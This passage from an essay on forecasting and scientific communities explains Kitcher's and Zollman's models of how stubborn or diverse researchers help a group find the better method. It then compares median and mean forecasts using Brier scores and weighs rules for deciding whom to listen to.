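He worked through a simpler case in which *N* chemists can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the most the method could achieve with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, the best number to assign to the better method is

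*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

The table applies this formula to 100 chemists with *k* set to 0.1, so each extra chemist closes about a tenth of the gap between a method's current chance and its maximum.

| Maximum chance of each method | Best split | Chance of success | Chance if everyone uses the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 53 and 47 | 89% | 60% |
| 60% and 10% | 59 and 41 | 70% | 60% |

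In the bottom row, 41 of the 100 chemists should work on a method that everyone expects to fail, because the other 59 are enough to get nearly everything the better method can offer. This result depends on how quickly extra people help. If *k* were 0.01, all 100 should use the better method in that row.

Kitcher also showed that vanity can produce a good split. Suppose the chemists want a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. If all 100 use the 60% method, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to the 30% method would have a 2.9% chance. Chemists would keep switching until 32 had moved, and the community's chance of success would then be within one percentage point of the best possible.

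The people who switch don't have to be hedgehogs. They know their method is probably worse, so, like the oil prospector, they are committed without being confident. Stubborn people become more useful when a method needs many workers before it makes any progress, because someone who switches alone then gains nothing. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors who can move a whole team might solve this. He was also grateful for people who wouldn't give up, such as Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston long after most chemists had dropped it, and Alexander du Toit, who kept developing Wegener's theory. Kitcher thought science was better off for having both, though only du Toit was right.

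Kitcher's chemists know each method's chances of success and can recognise a correct answer when they find one, but someone who hears a forecast of regime change usually has neither advantage.

### Zollman's stubborn researchers

The philosopher Kevin Zollman had research on stomach ulcers in mind when he built a model in which researchers have to learn how good each method is by using it. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until it was revived around 1980 by Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

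The model works as follows.

1. There are two methods, with success rates of 50% and 49.9%. The researchers don't know these rates.
2. Each researcher starts with a random opinion of each method, represented by two numbers, α and β. The success rate they expect is α / (α + β).
3. In each round, every researcher makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better.
4. They see their own results and those of their contacts. For each method, they add the successes to α and the failures to β, which is what Bayes' theorem requires.
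5. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone is using the better method.

Researchers don't learn how well a method works if none of them use it. Suppose a researcher expects one method to succeed 25% of the time when its real rate is 80%, and correctly expects another to succeed 75% of the time. She will probably keep using the second method and never discover that the first is better.

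Zollman found that groups whose members all saw each other's results were less likely to settle on the better method than groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results. If everyone sees the better method do badly at first by chance, they may all drop it at once, as most ulcer researchers did after Palmer's study.

Stubbornness can prevent this. The larger a researcher's α and β are at the start, the less each new result changes her estimate. A researcher who starts at 4 and 4 and sees eight successes in 12 attempts raises her estimate from 50% to 60%, but one who starts at 50 and 50 raises it only to about 52%. When Zollman allowed starting values in the thousands, the fully connected groups became the most reliable. But researchers who were both very stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A group does best when its members disagree long enough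 to test both methods properly and then agree.

Zollman's stubborn researchers have no special insight. They get their opinions at random and are as likely to be stubborn about the worse method as about the better one. A community benefits from having them, but a listener would not benefit from picking one and believing her.

They are also fairer to the evidence than Tetlock's hedgehogs, who changed their minds much less after failures than after successes. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* describes models of researchers who are biased towards what they already believe. Groups with a moderate bias did better than unbiased groups because they tested their options more thoroughly. With a stronger bias, researchers ignored theories they didn't favour, and the group could split into permanent camps.

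### How far the model holds

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner varied the numbers in Zollman's model and found that the benefit of limiting contact often disappeared (*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, 2016). They called less contact "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities, but they were more confident in his broader point that a period of diversity helps.

Sharing results does harm only when the methods are hard to tell apart, according to a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020). In Zollman's model, the methods' success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. If one researcher tries each method 1,000 times, the worse one will come out ahead about 47% of the time. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the worse method would almost never come out ahead, and a single round would usually be enough to identify the better one. Larger groups are also safer,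 because accurate results outweigh a few misleading ones. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran a similar model on records of real people's contacts and found that the community could reach the right answer, though less often on harder problems.

In simulations from *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), groups took longer to reach the truth when people discounted evidence from their neighbours. A listener who favours foxes can avoid some of this delay by discounting a hedgehog's conclusions while still using his data.

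Zollman's model has no regime changes because its success rates are fixed. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) models a changing world, where diversity can help people notice a change sooner. Separate, close-knit communities that heard from each other only occasionally did best. This is a reason to maintain several schools of thought, whether or not their members are hedgehogs.

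### When unreliable people make a reliable group

*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) proves that a group can find the best option even if none of its members could be relied on to find it alone. Suppose each member has a favourite option, which she tries in round *n* with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise she uses whatever has worked best so far. Alone, she may get stuck on a poor favourite that happened to succeed early. But if every option is someone's favourite and results spread through the group, somebody will keep testing the best one and the others will eventually copy her.

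Conversely, a method that works for one person can fail in a group. Suppose a researcher who works alone tries a random option with probability 1/*n* in round *n*. When she can also see two colleagues' results, she has three times as much evidence per round, so she cuts this probability to 1/*n*³. Alone, she would never stop experimenting, but in the group she and her colleagues will each make only about 1.2 random tries on average, however long they continue, and all three may settle on a poor option.

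The members with favourites succeed because they can still learn from other people's results, so these proofs don't justify every kind of stubbornness. The proofs also don't guarantee success by any particular time. The 1/*n* rule gives a favourite only about seven extra trials in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 in the first million. Individual reliability still matters too, since Mayo-Wilson and colleagues showed that a group always succeeds if all its members use methods that find the best option whatever their neighbours do.

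In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) doubt explanations that credit a real group's success to its members' irrationality. They think at least one well-known example makes more sense as cooperation.

Even if hedgehogs help their communities, that is not a reason to believe any one of them. A poor forecasting record alone is also not a reason to stop funding a hedgehog's research.

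### Foxes who borrow from hedgehogs

Forecasters can also divide their labour. Tetlock and Gardner suggested in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that people with one big idea may be better at raising good questions than at answering them. A hedgehog who believes that private debt causes every recession might be the first to ask how many households will default next year, while a fox might give a more accurate probability. This suggestion can't be tested with data from Tetlock's early study because he wrote the questions himself.

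The economist John Kay makes a similar case in *Teams of foxes make the best forecasts, but expert hedgehogs can help*. Mayland's forecast on the Millennium Prize Problems is an example, because he took account of Hassabis's bold claim without accepting it.

Bueno de Mesquita's hybrid method gathers facts from specialists and uses a single theory to make the forecast. In Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway*, he says he has published predictions before the outcomes were known and given Tetlock dozens of his students' studies to check.

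Gardner and Tetlock thought Bueno de Mesquita's approach might prove to be the best, but they wanted a neutral referee to test it and find out which part of it makes it accurate. They pointed out in Cato Unbound that beating 80% of the experts who supply the facts doesn't show that his theory adds accuracy, because a plain average of those experts' forecasts often beats that many of them too, as it did for Tetlock's hedgehogs. If the average of his experts' forecasts were as accurate as his model, the theory would add nothing.

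### What a median leaves out

Pooling many forecasts usually beats relying on one person, as the tournaments showed, but how much a lone warning affects the result depends on the type of average. Suppose eight advisers give an event a 2% chance and a ninth gives it 60%. The median is the middle forecast when all nine are in order. The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by nine. The geometric mean of the odds is the ninth root of the product of the nine odds. The table shows the Brier score for each average, where lower is better.

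| Average | Combined forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% | 0.0004 | 0.960 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 0.0010 | 0.937 |
| Mean | 8.4% | 0.0071 | 0.838 |

The median would still be 2% if the ninth adviser said 99%, or if three others joined her at 60%. It rises only when at least five of the nine advisers raise their forecasts. The median of informed people's forecasts will therefore nearly always hide a contrarian forecast. It also protects the listener from a crank, who could raise the mean to almost 13% by saying 99%.

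The mean gets a better Brier score than the median if more than about 5% of such lone warnings come true. The practical consequences can be much larger than the differences in score. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worthwhile when the chance that a warning comes true is above 5%. Over 100 lone warnings, a listener who uses the mean prepares every time and pays 100 units. One who uses the median never prepares, and loses 60 units if three warnings come true but 160 if eight do.

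A listener can use the median of nine opinions as his working estimate and also ask for the highest figure and the reasons behind it, much as Tschoegl's clients in Tokyo listened to several forecasters to learn the range of possibilities.

### Three rules compared

The simplest rule is to listen only to foxes. It takes little effort, and a confident speaker can't easily exploit it. The listener will still hear some of the hedgehogs' ideas, because foxes borrow them. But the rule depends on some people not following it. If every reader and funder ignored hedgehogs, fewer people would spend years developing one idea, and foxes would have less to borrow.

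Economists call this free-riding. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) models people who can learn from each other's experiments. In the model, more contact led to fewer experiments, but in very large populations the average person was no worse off because knowledge spread more widely. So free-riding is a weak objection to one newspaper reader listening only to foxes, but a stronger objection to a government doing the same when it pays for most of the research on a subject.

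A second rule is to take probabilities from foxes but also check a limited number of hedgehogs' warnings. In the example of 1,000 possible changes, if a listener can check only 20 of the hedgehog's 155 lone warnings and picks them at random, they will include about one real change on average. To do better, he has to pick the more probable warnings, but he may be drawn to the most vivid ones instead.

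The checkers may also be too easily persuaded, as Tetlock's foxes were by the scenarios about Canada. If a check confirmed 40% of the wrong warnings instead of 10%, its value in the earlier example would fall from 0.35 units to 0.07. Using checkers with different backgrounds might help. *Value of Independence between Experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis.

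Under the third rule, a listener ignores style and weights each claim by the evidence for it. This is the best rule for anyone who can follow the evidence. An engineer assessing a colleague's claim about a dam learns far more from her measurements of the cracks than from whether she says "however" or "moreover". But most listeners can't follow the evidence, which is why they wanted a rule about people in the first place. Judging by the evidence, they might also have preferred Ehrlich's claim to Wegener's. A listener could ask a fox who knows the subject to assess the evidence, but he would have to pay for the checks and again decide which claims were worth the money.
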